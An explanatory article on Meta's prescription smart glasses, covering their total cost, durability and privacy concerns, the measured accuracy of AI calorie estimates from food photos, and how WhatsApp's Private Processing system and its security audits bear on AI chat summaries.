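The advertised price of $499 covers only the frame. When Bell priced the pair Meta had supplied with a personal prescription, a blue-light filter and a scratch-resistant coating, the total came to just over $700 before tax and shipping. Bell estimated that more expensive options could nearly double the frame price.

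The Blayzer starts at £429 in the UK. Hughes paid more than £1,000 for a pair with varifocals and Transitions, a brand of lenses that darken in sunlight. If the frame cost £429, the lenses cost more than £570.

Hector, whose Transitions XTRActive lenses also darkened in the car, considered Transitions essential. Without them, a wearer has to choose between clear lenses, which are of little use in bright sun, and dark lenses, which are useless indoors. Henderson had found earlier Ray-Ban Meta sunglasses limiting for this reason, but could wear one pair for everything with varifocal Transitions lenses. People who want a single pair are therefore likely to choose the expensive lenses.

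The Optics frame itself costs about £50 more than the cheapest Gen 2 frame in the UK, and $120 more at US launch prices. Henderson pointed out that ordinary designer glasses can cost about as much as the Blayzer, a fair comparison that helps only people who already buy designer frames.

American buyers may be able to reduce the bill with vision insurance. The Gadgeteer's *Ray-Ban Meta Prescription Glasses* (2026), citing EssilorLuxottica, reports that participating retailers accept it, but Meta tells buyers that coverage depends on their plan's allowances. Many plans pay a fixed sum towards a frame. An allowance of $150, for instance, would bring Bell's $700 down to $550. Bell doubted that most people could use their plan, because not every optical practice stocks the frames.

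The other way is to pay from a health savings account (HSA) or flexible spending account (FSA), which let Americans set aside untaxed income for medical costs. In describing what these accounts cover, one passage of Meta's prescription guide mentions lenses and coatings, while another includes the frame. For someone who pays 22% federal income tax, the saving on Bell's configuration would be about $154 if the whole $700 qualifies, but $44 if only the $200 for lenses does. The account's administrator decides whether to accept the claim, so buyers may want to check first, because the frame also contains a camera and speakers.

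Conversation Focus, which makes the person opposite easier to hear, is free for three hours a month. Engadget reported that longer use requires a Meta One subscription at $20 a month. That is $240 a year, more than Bell's lenses cost. Bell expected Meta to put more features behind a subscription by the end of 2026.

### When the prescription changes

New lenses are a regular expense for many glasses wearers. Buying Bell's configuration and replacing the lenses at the end of the first and second years would cost about $1,100 before tax. At Hughes's prices, the glasses and one later change of lenses would cost roughly £1,570.

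Lenses for an ordinary frame can cost just as much, but an electronic frame has more ways to fail. Opticians cut lenses to fit one frame, so if the battery or a circuit fails while the prescription is still current, the owner may lose good lenses too, unless the same model is still on sale and a technician can move them to a new frame.

Buying lenses elsewhere can widen the choice. Android Central later tried lenses from two outside suppliers, Lensology and SVED, in Oakley Meta frames at home, and recommended both. The reviewer advised pushing each lens into the frame really hard, even if it feels as though the glasses will break. Outside lenses add to the cost, and a buyer who changes their mind may have to pay to return them. Fitting them at home also voids the warranty on the Ray-Ban frames.

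### A year with one pair

Android Central's *The Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses are my gadget of the year* is the longest account of relying on Meta's glasses. Its reviewer, Brady Snyder, needs glasses from waking until bedtime and wore an earlier Ray-Ban Meta model every day for a year. The pair cost nearly $1,000 with Transitions lenses.

Snyder loved the camera and the speakers. But the frame often slipped, felt uncomfortable around the ears and gradually stretched. It was also harder to bend back into shape than an ordinary frame. With heavy use, the battery lasted a few hours. The only sensible time to charge the glasses was at night, and sometimes the contacts in the case didn't connect, so the glasses had no charge in the morning.

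Then a hairline crack let water in, and the glasses broke. Snyder was without them for weeks while looking for a replacement. A LensCrafters protection plan cut the price of the new pair to about $100. Finally, Snyder's eyesight worsened and the new prescription fell outside the range the frame could take, which ended the experiment.

Some of this no longer applies, because Meta has since widened the prescription range, Gen 2 batteries last longer, and the Optics frames can be adjusted to stop the slipping. Nobody has yet shown that the Optics frames are more durable. They went on sale in April 2026, so the first buyers have owned them for less than eight months. A crack that takes a year to appear would not turn up in a trial of two or three weeks.

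A spare pair of ordinary glasses deals with most of these risks. An old pair will do if the prescription is still close enough. Otherwise, the budget for the smart glasses should include a spare pair, along with a protection plan that covers both the electronics and the lenses.

### The case against a smart main pair

In November, Engadget published *AI glasses can replace your prescription glasses, but should they?* (Espósito, 2026), which argued that weight and privacy may make AI glasses a poor choice as prescription glasses. Although opticians stand to gain from selling such glasses, the Canadian optometry chain FYidoctors advises people to consider waiting if they need all-day battery life or have strong concerns about recording.

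Hector wore the Scriber for hours without discomfort, and Hughes found the Blayzer to be the first pair of smart glasses that stayed comfortable all day without someone else having to reposition them. These trials are good evidence that some people can comfortably wear glasses weighing 50 g, but not that everyone can.

Privacy is harder to resolve, because the problem depends on other people's reactions. A wearer can take off smart sunglasses where filming is forbidden, but Hackaday's *Meta's Ray-Ban Display Glasses and the New Glassholes* (2025) asks what someone should do if their smart glasses are the only prescription pair they have with them. Switching the camera off doesn't help much, since staff can't easily check. The problem comes up more often as restrictions spread. Parvez's *Some places have already banned AI glasses* (2026) lists courtrooms, schools and theatres among the places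 with bans. Wearers can skip the theatre, but they may have to attend jury duty or a school meeting.

Hector had worn earlier Meta glasses without worry but was nervous about wearing the Scriber in public, fearing that a stranger might become violent. More than half of the respondents to a poll in one of Hector's articles wanted smart glasses banned. They chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of the public, but the result helps explain Hector's nervousness. Bell thought it unfair to call every wearer a creep but advised buyers to consider how others might react before spending $700. Several people told Bell they hadn't realised the Scriber was a smart pair. Being hard to recognise spares the wearer some hostility, but it also worries people who don't want a camera pointed at them.

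Hughes objected that the debate often leaves out disabled people. A camera on the face lets someone who can't hold a phone take a picture, show a friend a problem or ask for remote help. Hughes thought the privacy concerns still applied, and wanted wearers to be open and considerate in homes, care settings and workplaces. But for someone who can't hold a phone, the camera may be the main reason to buy the glasses, and leaving them at home means going without that help.

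Bell (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) review*, found the third generation of the glasses only slightly better than other recent models and too expensive. The audio-only glasses have no camera and much better battery life, according to Bell (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses review*. Having no camera removes the main reason for the bans, although a guard may not be able to tell these glasses from a pair with one. It also means they can't take photos, including for logging meals, or answer questions about what the wearer is looking at.

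## How well AI can track nutrition from a photo or a voice prompt

In March 2026, Meta promised a food log that would record meals from photos or spoken descriptions and use that record to give advice. Road to VR's *Meta Inches Into Health Wearables with New Food Logging Feature* called the process somewhat manual, because wearers have to enter their own nutrition goals and ask Meta AI to log each meal. The glasses can relay data from a Garmin watch but don't connect to Apple Health or Samsung Health, so the assistant often wouldn't have data on how much the wearer had exercised.

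Meta gave no accuracy figures when it announced the feature, and nobody outside the company appears to have tested the log itself. The best evidence comes from researchers who showed other AI models photos of food whose contents were known, and from a reviewer who asked Meta's glasses for nutrition estimates.

### From a picture to a calorie count

To estimate the energy in a meal, software has to identify each food, judge how much of it there is, find the energy in a gram of that food, and multiply. It then adds up everything on the plate:

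E = m₁e₁ + m₂e₂ + …

Here m is the weight of a food in grams and e is its energy per gram, in kilocalories (kcal, the "calories" on food labels). For example, a plate might hold 180 g of cooked rice at 1.3 kcal per gram, 120 g of chicken breast at 1.65 and 80 g of broccoli at 0.35. The total is 234 + 198 + 28, or 460 kcal. The same sum gives the protein, fat or salt in a meal if e is replaced by the amount of that nutrient per gram of food.

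Errors also multiply. If the software judges the portions 20% too large and the energy per gram 10% too high, the total is 32% too high (1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32), and the plate of chicken and rice is logged at 607 kcal. If it instead judges the energy per gram 10% too low, the total is only 8% too high (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). A nearly correct calorie count can therefore come from two bad guesses, and the figures for protein and fat may still be far off.

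Misidentifying the food in the first step can cause much larger errors. *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* (Fridolfsson, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini mistook falafel for meatballs in one photo and overestimated the protein by 360%. Anthropic's Claude mistook a plate of scrambled eggs for pasta and overestimated the carbohydrate by 1,788%.

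A general-purpose model can go through all the steps in a single answer. Developers used to improve such answers by having the model look up each food in a nutrition database. Coburn, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-KNEAD* that current models' direct estimates match or beat this lookup method. They built a lookup system anyway, because it leaves an item-by-item record that a dietitian can check. The system's portion estimates also beat those of two leading commercial models, by about 30% and 53%, on a set of meals that dietitians had verified.

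Meta hasn't said whether its log will itemise the foods in a meal or show only a single total. In an itemised log, a wearer could spot the word "meatballs" and correct it, but a single total wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### What one picture leaves out

A small plate close to the camera can look the same size as a large plate further away. A model that overestimates every length by 10% will overestimate volume by 33%, because volume depends on three dimensions (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). A fork or another object of known size in the picture helps with scale, but a photo of a curry still shows only its surface. In Fridolfsson and colleagues' study, ChatGPT estimated that a large, 480 g portion of lentil curry weighed 255 g.

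Software can estimate depth by comparing two pictures taken from different positions. *AI-enabled wearable cameras for assisting dietary assessment in African populations* (Lo, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) lists two such methods with average volume errors of about 8–10%, although their developers tested them on small selections of food. The Optics frames have one camera, which could in principle take two pictures a moment apart as the wearer's head moves, but Meta has so far described only "a quick photo".

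Other information isn't in the picture at all. A tablespoon of oil contains about 120 kcal, and much of it soaks into the food. Bread hides the butter and cheese in a sandwich, and regular Coke looks just like the sugar-free version.

The wearer can fill some of these gaps by speaking. Rodríguez-Jiménez, Martín-del-Campo-Becerra and colleagues (2025), in *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5*, measured how much this could help. They gave ChatGPT-5 photos of 195 dishes, and its calorie estimates were off by 31% on average. When they added facts that are hard to see, such as the type and amount of fat, the sweetener and the kind of meat, the error fell to 24%. The average error for fat fell from 8.7 g to 5.9 g, while the error for protein hardly changed. With a full list of ingredients and amounts, the calorie error was 14%.

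When the researchers took the photo away and kept the ingredient list, accuracy got worse again. So a wearer would do best to combine the two, for example by photographing a stir-fry and mentioning the spoonful of oil. That works at home, but few people know how much oil a restaurant used. Listing every ingredient with its weight would bring back the chore the glasses are supposed to remove.

A photo taken before a meal also can't show what the person left on the plate. If someone logs a 900 kcal dish but eats only two-thirds of it, the record is 50% too high, even if the model estimated the dish perfectly. In *DietDelta*, Vinod, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) propose comparing photos from before and after the meal, which would fix this if the wearer remembers to take the second one.

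### How large the errors are

Fridolfsson and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of the recent tests. They cooked most of the meals, weighed the food on a calibrated scale and photographed it in small, medium and large portions on the same plate with the same cutlery. In September 2024, they gave the 52 photos to three models and told them to judge size from the plate and cutlery. Energy estimates from ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were each off by an average of 36%, and those from Gemini 1.5 Pro by 64%.

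The largest test used newer models. In *Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images* (2026), Nakagawa and Yamamoto gave three Claude models 691 photos of Japanese meals and 1,463 of American ones. Median energy errors ranged from 33% to 52%, and the small Haiku model did worst on both sets.

| Study | Models | Photos | Source of true values | Energy error from photo alone |
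|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridolfsson and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52 | Weighed food; labels for ready meals | 36%, 36% and 64% (mean) |
| Rodríguez-Jiménez and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | 195 | Recipes and food records; 25 dishes weighed | 31% (mean); 20% on weighed dishes |
| Nakagawa and Yamamoto | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 2,154 | Dietitians' calculations and food records | 33–52% (median) |

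ChatGPT-5's 20% error on weighed dishes is the best result in the table, but it is based on 25 dishes, and each photo included a ruler. The researchers' uncertainty range is 12% to 31%. For many of the other photos, the "true" values came from the food records of the people who ate the meals, so some of the apparent model error may be error in those records.

The results show little clear progress between the second and third studies. Both used photos from SNAPMe, a public collection of American meals. ChatGPT-5 had a median energy error of 28% on 74 of them, while Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, had 33% on nearly all the photos of unpackaged food. The samples differ too much to rank the two models. The leading models of December 2026 are newer than those tested and may well be better at recognising food and judging its size. None of the three studies included Muse Spark, which Meta uses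 on the glasses.

Model size also matters. In *Benchmarking and Improving Foundation Model Dietary Estimates from Meal Images*, Mu, Sun and He (2025) tested seven full-size and lightweight models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families. On phone photos, the full-size models beat a system trained specifically for nutrition with a depth camera. In a preliminary test on packaged products, Nakagawa and Yamamoto found that the small Haiku model gave the same answer, 280 kcal, for almost 18% of the items. If Meta chose a small model to save money, the log could fill up with guesses that look like precise measurements.

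Nakagawa and Yamamoto attribute most of the error to portion size because Sonnet's calorie estimates for Japanese meals usually agreed with its own estimates of protein, fat and carbohydrate. That agreement doesn't show that Sonnet identified the food correctly, since a model could mistake a fatty sauce for a starchy one and still produce figures that add up. The other studies support the same conclusion better. Fridolfsson and colleagues, for example, deliberately varied the portions and found that accuracy fell as portions grew.

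All three models in that experiment tended to underestimate large portions. For every extra 100 kcal on the plate, estimated energy minus true energy fell by 45 kcal for ChatGPT and 34 kcal for Claude. These two models' errors on small and large meals roughly cancelled out, so their average bias was close to zero.

If a wearer trying to eat less cut their dinner from 600 to 400 kcal, a log that followed ChatGPT's pattern would show a drop of only about 110 kcal, and they might conclude that the smaller dinner was hardly worth it. For someone with a large appetite, the log would make big meals look moderate.

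Salt was harder to estimate than energy, with median errors of 45–64% on meals in Nakagawa and Yamamoto's study. Cooks add most of it in forms that can't be seen. Someone tracking salt for their blood pressure would learn more from a food label.

### Compared with a food diary

The usual alternative to a photo log is a person's own account of what they ate, which is often wrong too. Researchers can check these accounts with doubly labelled water, a test that measures how much energy a person burns. If the person's weight is stable, they must be eating about the same amount. Fridolfsson and colleagues cite such studies that found errors of 20–50% in people's reported energy intake, and argue that ChatGPT and Claude are about as accurate as traditional self-reports.

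The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models' 36% is an error per photo, whereas diary errors usually refer to a person's average over several days. Random errors shrink when someone averages many meals. If the errors on 21 meals of similar size were independent and centred on zero, an average error of 36% per meal would fall to 36/√21, or about 8%, for the week. Averaging doesn't reduce repeated mistakes, and a model that misses the oil in one stir-fry will probably miss it in the next.

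Tests of whole days show a larger problem. *Limited validity of an AI-powered app for dietary assessment*, a study from March 2026, compared a photo app called SNAQ with doubly labelled water in 20 women with obesity. Over seven days, the app's calorie estimates were 25% too low on average. Estimates from the women's recall of the previous 24 hours were 50% too low, so the app was better for the group as a whole. But it was close to useless for individuals, because most people's errors were expected to fall anywhere from 3,707 kcal a day too low to 2,073 too high.

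In a New Zealand pilot, the photo app did no better than 24-hour recall. *An automated image-based dietary assessment application* reports that the app's estimates were about 430 kcal a day below the energy people burned, and the recall estimates were about 410 kcal below. The researchers estimated energy use with breath measurements and a wrist sensor, a less direct check than doubly labelled water.

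Much of the shortfall in both studies may come from food that people forgot to photograph. People also tend to eat less while they are recording their food, which would make even an accurate log fall below their normal energy use. Glasses could help with forgotten photos because taking a photo with them is quicker than getting out a phone, but the wearer still has to remember to do it.

A log that consistently undercounts calories can lead to bad advice. If it undercounts by 25%, someone who aims for 2,000 kcal a day and eats 2,400 would see only 1,800. Meta AI might then suggest a 200 kcal snack to a person already 400 kcal over the target.

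### Cameras worn on the face

Food photos are harder to take well from glasses because the wearer doesn't choose a good angle. Lo and colleagues built EgoDiet, a system for cameras on glasses and on the chest, which estimates the camera's tilt from the shape of the plate. A round plate looks circular from directly above, but from 42 degrees above the table it looks about two-thirds as tall as it is wide.

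In London, 13 people of Ghanaian or Kenyan origin wore the cameras while eating until they were full. The researchers weighed the food before and after the meal to measure how much each person had eaten. EgoDiet's average error in portion weight was 32%, compared with 40% for dietitians who looked at the images. In a second trial, with ten households in Ghana, its error was 28%, compared with 32.5% for 24-hour recall.

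These results are promising for a system that requires no action from the wearer. But they cover only weight, and calorie estimates would also include errors in energy per gram. The researchers also trained part of EgoDiet on African dishes and containers, so it might do worse on an American breakfast.

The closest study to Meta's plan, *DietGlance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), used Aria, Meta's research glasses. It combined a motion sensor, a microphone and a camera to detect when someone was eating. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, identified the food and estimated the amounts, and a second step looked up information in a nutrition library. Across 144 meals from 33 people in everyday life, the energy estimates differed from those of nutrition experts by 9%. The difference was 10–13% for carbohydrate, protein and fat, and 75% for potassium.

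The 9 percent figure looks far better than any result in the table above, but the experts worked from images of the same meals and a database, not from weighed food. Both the experts and the system could miss the oil in a dish and still agree. The figure is therefore good evidence that AI can imitate a dietitian looking at a picture, but much weaker evidence about what the person ate.

Participants made a manageable 27 corrections over the 144 meals, many of them to drinks, such as changing Coke to Coke Zero. Shared dishes were more difficult. For a later trial, the researchers asked how many people were eating and assumed that everyone took an equal share, which is inaccurate when some people eat more than others.

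In that later trial, 16 people used the system for four weeks and didn't log 23% of their meals. Some skipped logging because the Aria battery ran down, and others because they needed glasses to see and the researchers couldn't fit their prescriptions. This is the strongest argument for putting a food log on the Optics frames in particular, since someone who already wears them all day has the camera at every meal.

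### Logging without a prompt

Meta wants the glasses to eventually recognise a meal and log it by themselves. Gizmodo doubted this would work in *Meta Smart Glasses Can Now Track All the Food*, because the camera would have to record all the time, which would quickly drain the battery.

Research devices suggest that tracking meals doesn't require continuous video. *Wearable Camera-Based Dietary Assessment of Mother–Father Dyads* describes the AIM-2, a small camera that clips onto ordinary glasses and takes a picture every 15 seconds. Motion and other sensor data help show when the wearer is eating, and a nutritionist then reviews the images. Jiang and colleagues similarly used sensors to pick out the important moments of a meal.

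Gizmodo's privacy objection is harder to answer. A picture every 15 seconds adds up to 3,360 over a 14-hour day, and most wouldn't show food. A motion sensor that turned the camera on only at mealtimes would cut that number sharply, but the camera would still photograph the other people at the table.

### What happened on Meta's glasses

Karissa Bell's trial of the Scriber for Engadget is the most useful account of asking the glasses about nutrition. Bell tested the spoken estimates Meta AI already gives, not the promised food log, and the assistant was already running on Muse Spark.

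When Bell said "tell me the nutrition info for this", the glasses took a photo, identified the food and gave an estimate. When Bell asked "how many calories is this?", the assistant said it was checking but didn't take a photo, then asked Bell to describe the food. It did use the camera when Bell looked at a cat and asked whether it was a high-protein snack, and it recognized the question as a joke.

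The estimates had problems too. For a very small avocado, Meta AI gave the values for a medium one. If the small avocado weighed two-thirds as much, those values were 50% too high. The assistant correctly called a pizza Sicilian-style but got the toppings and the number of slices wrong. If a wearer eats "two slices," a wrong slice count makes the portion estimate wrong.

Bell didn't consider these major mistakes and expected Meta to fix many of them. The avocado is the more worrying example, because the model seems to have assumed a standard serving. Fridolfsson and colleagues found the same problem when they used short, simple prompts. Their models' estimates didn't reflect the visible size of the food until the researchers added an instruction to compare it with other objects in the picture. Meta could build such an instruction into the assistant so that wearers wouldn't have to say it.

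One reviewer testing a few foods can't establish an error rate. A proper test would resemble the one in *Agreement Between an Artificial Intelligence-Based Meal Image Recognition System* (Sunto, Aizawa and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 university students recorded their food for ten days with a photo app and scales at the same time. Nobody appears to have published such a trial with Meta's glasses.

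### Whether a food log changes what people eat

An inaccurate food log can still be useful, because someone who sees that they ate crisps three evenings in a row may change their habits without knowing the exact calories. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' four-week trial said they ate more vegetables and skipped fewer breakfasts, and their recorded intake of energy, fat and carbohydrate fell.

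But the trial had no control group, and the system that gave the advice also measured the results. Participants knew researchers were watching, received about $17 a week and left almost a quarter of their meals out of the record. They may have eaten better, or worn the glasses less often for unhealthy meals.

*Effectiveness of a Smartphone Application for Weight Loss Compared With Usual Care* (Laing et al., 2014) reports a randomised trial that introduced overweight patients at American clinics to the calorie-counting app MyFitnessPal. After six months, they had lost no more weight than patients who received only usual care. Most patients in the app group rarely used it after the first month.

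Those patients had to search for foods and enter them by hand, a step the glasses would largely remove. *Calorie-Counting Apps for Monitoring and Managing Calorie Intake in Adults*, a 2026 review, found that users generally prefer apps that let them log food quickly. Easier logging might keep people logging for longer, but only a trial could show whether they would also lose weight.

Food logs can harm some people. *My Fitness Pal Calorie Tracker Usage in the Eating Disorders* (Levinson, Fewell and Brosof, 2017) surveyed 105 people with a diagnosed eating disorder. About three-quarters had used the app, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. The survey can't show that the app caused harm, since people who already worry about food are more likely to count calories.

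*Introducing Dietary Self-Monitoring to Undergraduate Women via a Calorie Counting App* (Hahn and colleagues, 2021) tested whether calorie tracking raises eating-disorder risk. The study randomly assigned some women to use MyFitnessPal for about a month and found no increase in risk, but it included only women whose risk was low to begin with. Together, the two studies suggest that calorie tracking is safe for many people but a bad idea for someone with a current or past eating disorder.

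Meta's plan to limit the feature to adults would keep out many vulnerable teenagers if they give their real age, but it would not protect adults with an eating disorder. Automatic logging would carry an extra risk for them, because they could no longer avoid the numbers by not opening an app. An easy way to hide calories or switch off the log would help, as would keeping praise for eating very little out of the advice.

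### Rules on diet apps

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It doesn't normally apply to a food log that someone chooses to keep in the Meta AI app.

The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule fills part of this gap. Since 2024, it has expressly covered apps and connected devices that track diet, as long as the record can draw on more than one source. A log that combines meal photos with data from a fitness app would probably qualify. The company would then have to tell users if someone obtained their health data without permission, or if the company itself disclosed the data without their authorisation. Washington state's My Health My Data Act goes further and requires consent before a company collects health data that it doesn't need for the service. That law might not cover a simple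 list of meals, but it would very likely cover a list with the goal "lower my blood sugar". Engadget notes that Meta can use photos from nutrition questions to train its AI.

Medical-device rules depend mainly on what a company says its product is for. US law exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. Meta's example question, "What should I eat to increase my energy?", fits that description. If Meta told people with diabetes to use the log to calculate insulin doses, the Food and Drug Administration would probably treat the software as a medical device.

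From photos alone, ChatGPT-5's estimates of the carbohydrate in a dish were off by an average of 11.7 g. For someone who takes one unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, an error that size would change the dose for a meal by more than one unit. Nakagawa and Yamamoto advise against relying on photo estimates alone for diabetes, kidney disease or abnormal blood fats. Kidney patients have particular reason to be careful, because many must limit potassium, the nutrient on which Jiang and colleagues' glasses did worst.

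## Whether WhatsApp summaries keep messages private

The other feature Meta promised in March 2026 was spoken summaries of WhatsApp chats, which cover other people's messages as well as the wearer's own. Meta gave "What did Jamie suggest for dinner?" as an example of a question about a single detail. The glasses can already read WhatsApp messages aloud one at a time, but UploadVR considered that too much for a fast-moving group chat.

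Meta wrote that these interactions "are processed on-device and remain private with end-to-end encryption". Because the feature has no confirmed release, outsiders haven't been able to check this. For the summaries WhatsApp has offered on phones since June 2025, the phone instead sends the messages to a sealed system on Meta's servers called Private Processing. Two security firms have examined that system in detail. Meta could also use it for the glasses if a model on the wearer's own hardware turned out to be too weak.

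### Why summaries are awkward for encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the intended recipients can read a message. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) explains that the sender's phone scrambles the text before sending it to the platform, which cannot unscramble it. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol for this, according to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*.

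WhatsApp's encryption has held up fairly well under academic study. In *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations*, Nasrabadi, Künnemann and Nemati (2025) reconstructed a formal model of WhatsApp from the app's compiled code. They proved that it has forward secrecy, meaning someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. They also confirmed a known weakness in how WhatsApp recovers after an attacker has cloned a user's device, and found places where the app departs from its published specification. They did not study AI summaries.

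The privacy of a WhatsApp summary depends on which computer runs the language model and who controls it. The model can't summarise encrypted text, so that computer has to hold the readable messages while the model works. The recipient's phone already has them, but if it passed them on to an ordinary online chatbot, the chatbot's operator could read them, even though encryption had protected them on the way to the phone.

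### Which device Meta means

Meta hasn't specified whether "on-device" means the glasses or the phone, and it uses "device" for both. In Meta's *How to call and message on AI glasses*, "your device" reads a dictated message back to the wearer, so it means the glasses. Meta also promises on that page that phone numbers and contact history "will stay on your devices", which must include the phone.

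The summary model is more likely to run on the phone than on the glasses. The messages are already on the phone, and wearers connect WhatsApp to the glasses through the Meta AI app. A phone also has far more memory and a bigger battery. A model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 1.5 GB if each parameter takes up 4 bits. A recent phone can handle that, but 50 g glasses that slow down when they get warm would struggle to. Meta did get live translation to run on the glasses, so a very small summary model might run there too.

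Either choice would be good for privacy, because no server would need access to the messages. The wearer would still have to trust both the phone's operating system and Meta's software not to send a copy elsewhere. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, cites a warning from Meredith Whittaker of the messaging app Signal that an AI built into the operating system could read messages from any app, however well that app encrypts them.

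If the feature arrives, owners can test whether the model runs on their own hardware by turning off the phone's internet connection, leaving Bluetooth on, and asking for a summary of messages they have already received. If they hear one, it does. If they don't, the result is less clear, because the assistant might need the internet only to understand speech. That would also affect privacy, since the question about Jamie itself reveals a name and a topic. Meta's promise covers "these interactions", which ought to include the question, but Meta hasn't said so explicitly.

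Meta might also have used "on-device" loosely to describe Private Processing, which would contradict its own definitions. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes the system as server-based and meant for cases where "on-device processing capabilities are insufficient". Meta put summaries in that category in 2025. Small models have improved since then, so summaries could plausibly run on a phone now, though perhaps only on expensive ones. Meta hasn't published a list of phones that would qualify.

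### How Private Processing works

To request a summary, a WhatsApp user taps a banner marked "Summarize privately" above their unread messages, according to Engadget's *AI-powered chat summaries are coming to WhatsApp*. The app then obtains an anonymous token, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without showing which one. It connects to Meta through a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. Fastly can see the phone's internet address but can't read the encrypted request, which it passes to Meta without the address. Meta's load balancer then picks a server without using information that identifies the user.

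Before the phone sends any messages, it checks what software that server is running. This is called remote attestation. When the server starts up, a security processor inside its AMD chip computes a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. For each new connection, the chip signs a statement that contains three things:

- the fingerprint
- the server's public key for this connection
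- a random number that the phone has just sent

The phone verifies that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip with recent security patches. It also checks for proof that Cloudflare, another outside company, has recorded the fingerprint in a log of approved software. The random number shows that the statement isn't a copy of an old one, and the public key ties the statement to the machine the phone is connected to. If any check fails, the app doesn't send the messages.

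If the checks succeed, the phone and the server agree on a short-lived key that Meta's other systems don't have, and the phone encrypts the messages with it before sending them. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) report in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that, in the version they examined, the phone sent the text of each message, its type, the sender's display name, a random request number and the phone's country setting. It did not send photos, audio, video or messages that had already disappeared.

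The messages arrive in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated computer that runs as software on a server. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the rest of the server can't read it. Software there passes the text to a summary model in a separate confidential virtual machine, and a second model checks whether the draft complies with Meta's content standards. The summary returns to the phone, again encrypted. The virtual machines keep no copy, so the phone has to resend the earlier conversation for a follow-up question.

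The designs ask users to trust different parties:

| Design | Where readable text exists | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted chat without AI | Members' own devices | WhatsApp's app and the other members |
| Summary on the user's hardware | Members' own devices | The same, plus the summary software |
| Private Processing | Members' devices and sealed machines at Meta | The same, plus AMD's and NVIDIA's chips, Meta's unpublished code, and Fastly and Cloudflare |
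| Ordinary online assistant | Members' devices and the operator's servers | The operator's staff, security and privacy policy |

### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine Private Processing before launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) wrote the Trail of Bits report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, and Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote NCC Group's. Both teams had access to source code that the public can't see.

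| | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks | 115 person-days |
| Problems found | 28, of which 8 high severity | 21 |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | None |
| Left open | 8, all low severity or informational | 5, all low severity or informational |

Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see messages during processing or that the servers kept them afterwards. They also confirmed that the WhatsApp app won't connect to a server that shows evidence of tampering.

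But before the fixes, someone inside Meta could have bypassed that protection in several ways. The server loaded some settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint, so an insider could have changed how the software behaved without changing the fingerprint. The phone also accepted whatever security patch level the server reported. And because the signed statements didn't include a random number from the phone, an attacker who broke into one machine once could have impersonated it indefinitely. Meta now checks those settings, verifies the patch level against a certificate signed by AMD, and ties each statement to a single connection.

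Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Meta itself was supplying the keys that phones used to reach the relay system. Meta could have singled out particular people by giving them special keys. Phones now get these keys from an outside company.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model as patched, but the full report lists two of the eight high-severity problems as only partly resolved. The number of serious flaws shows why the audits were worthwhile, but it doesn't necessarily mean the design is unsound. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws were in how Meta built the system, and that sealed hardware can support private AI features if developers are rigorous about the details.

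Both audits date from the first half of 2025, when Meta was still changing the code. Neither team tested physical attacks on the servers or reviewed Fastly's and Cloudflare's systems. Hess and colleagues found that the sealed machines didn't yet verify their NVIDIA graphics chips, and recommended another review once Meta had built that check. Meta's current white paper describes the check as part of the start-up process.

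### Who could still read the messages

The remaining technical worry is physical access. Hess and colleagues note that AMD doesn't design its chips to withstand advanced physical attacks, and the servers are in Meta's own buildings. The ACLU argues that this defeats the purpose of end-to-end encryption, which is to spare people from having to trust the company that carries their messages, since a company can face hackers, political pressure and court orders. The ACLU points to research that used inexpensive equipment to expose memory that chips from AMD and other makers should have kept secret. It concludes that Meta could "probably peek" if it wanted to cheat or was forced to.

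That goes further than the audits do, but the auditors share the underlying concern. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible only if the public log identifies individual chips, so that phones trust only machines Meta owns. Meta's white paper now includes "authorized host identities" among the items Meta logs.

The relay gives some further protection, because an attacker who controls one server can't choose whose messages reach it. If one server in 1,000 were compromised and each request went to a random server, someone who asked for 100 summaries would have a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of reaching a compromised server at least once. This makes it difficult to spy on a particular person, but it is poor protection against an attacker who wants anybody's messages. The choice of server isn't fully random, because Meta picks servers partly by region, and Hess and colleagues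 listed targeting by region among their findings.

Private Processing doesn't store messages, so a court order for old ones would get nothing from it. An order to change the software would be more dangerous. The altered version would need its own entry in Cloudflare's log, where researchers might notice it, but they would have to work out what it does from compiled code because Meta gives eligible researchers the binaries, not the full source code. Outsiders also can't rebuild those binaries to confirm what went into them. Meta keeps the models and their instructions private too. A hidden instruction could change what a summary omits, although the sealed machine should still stop the messages from leaving.

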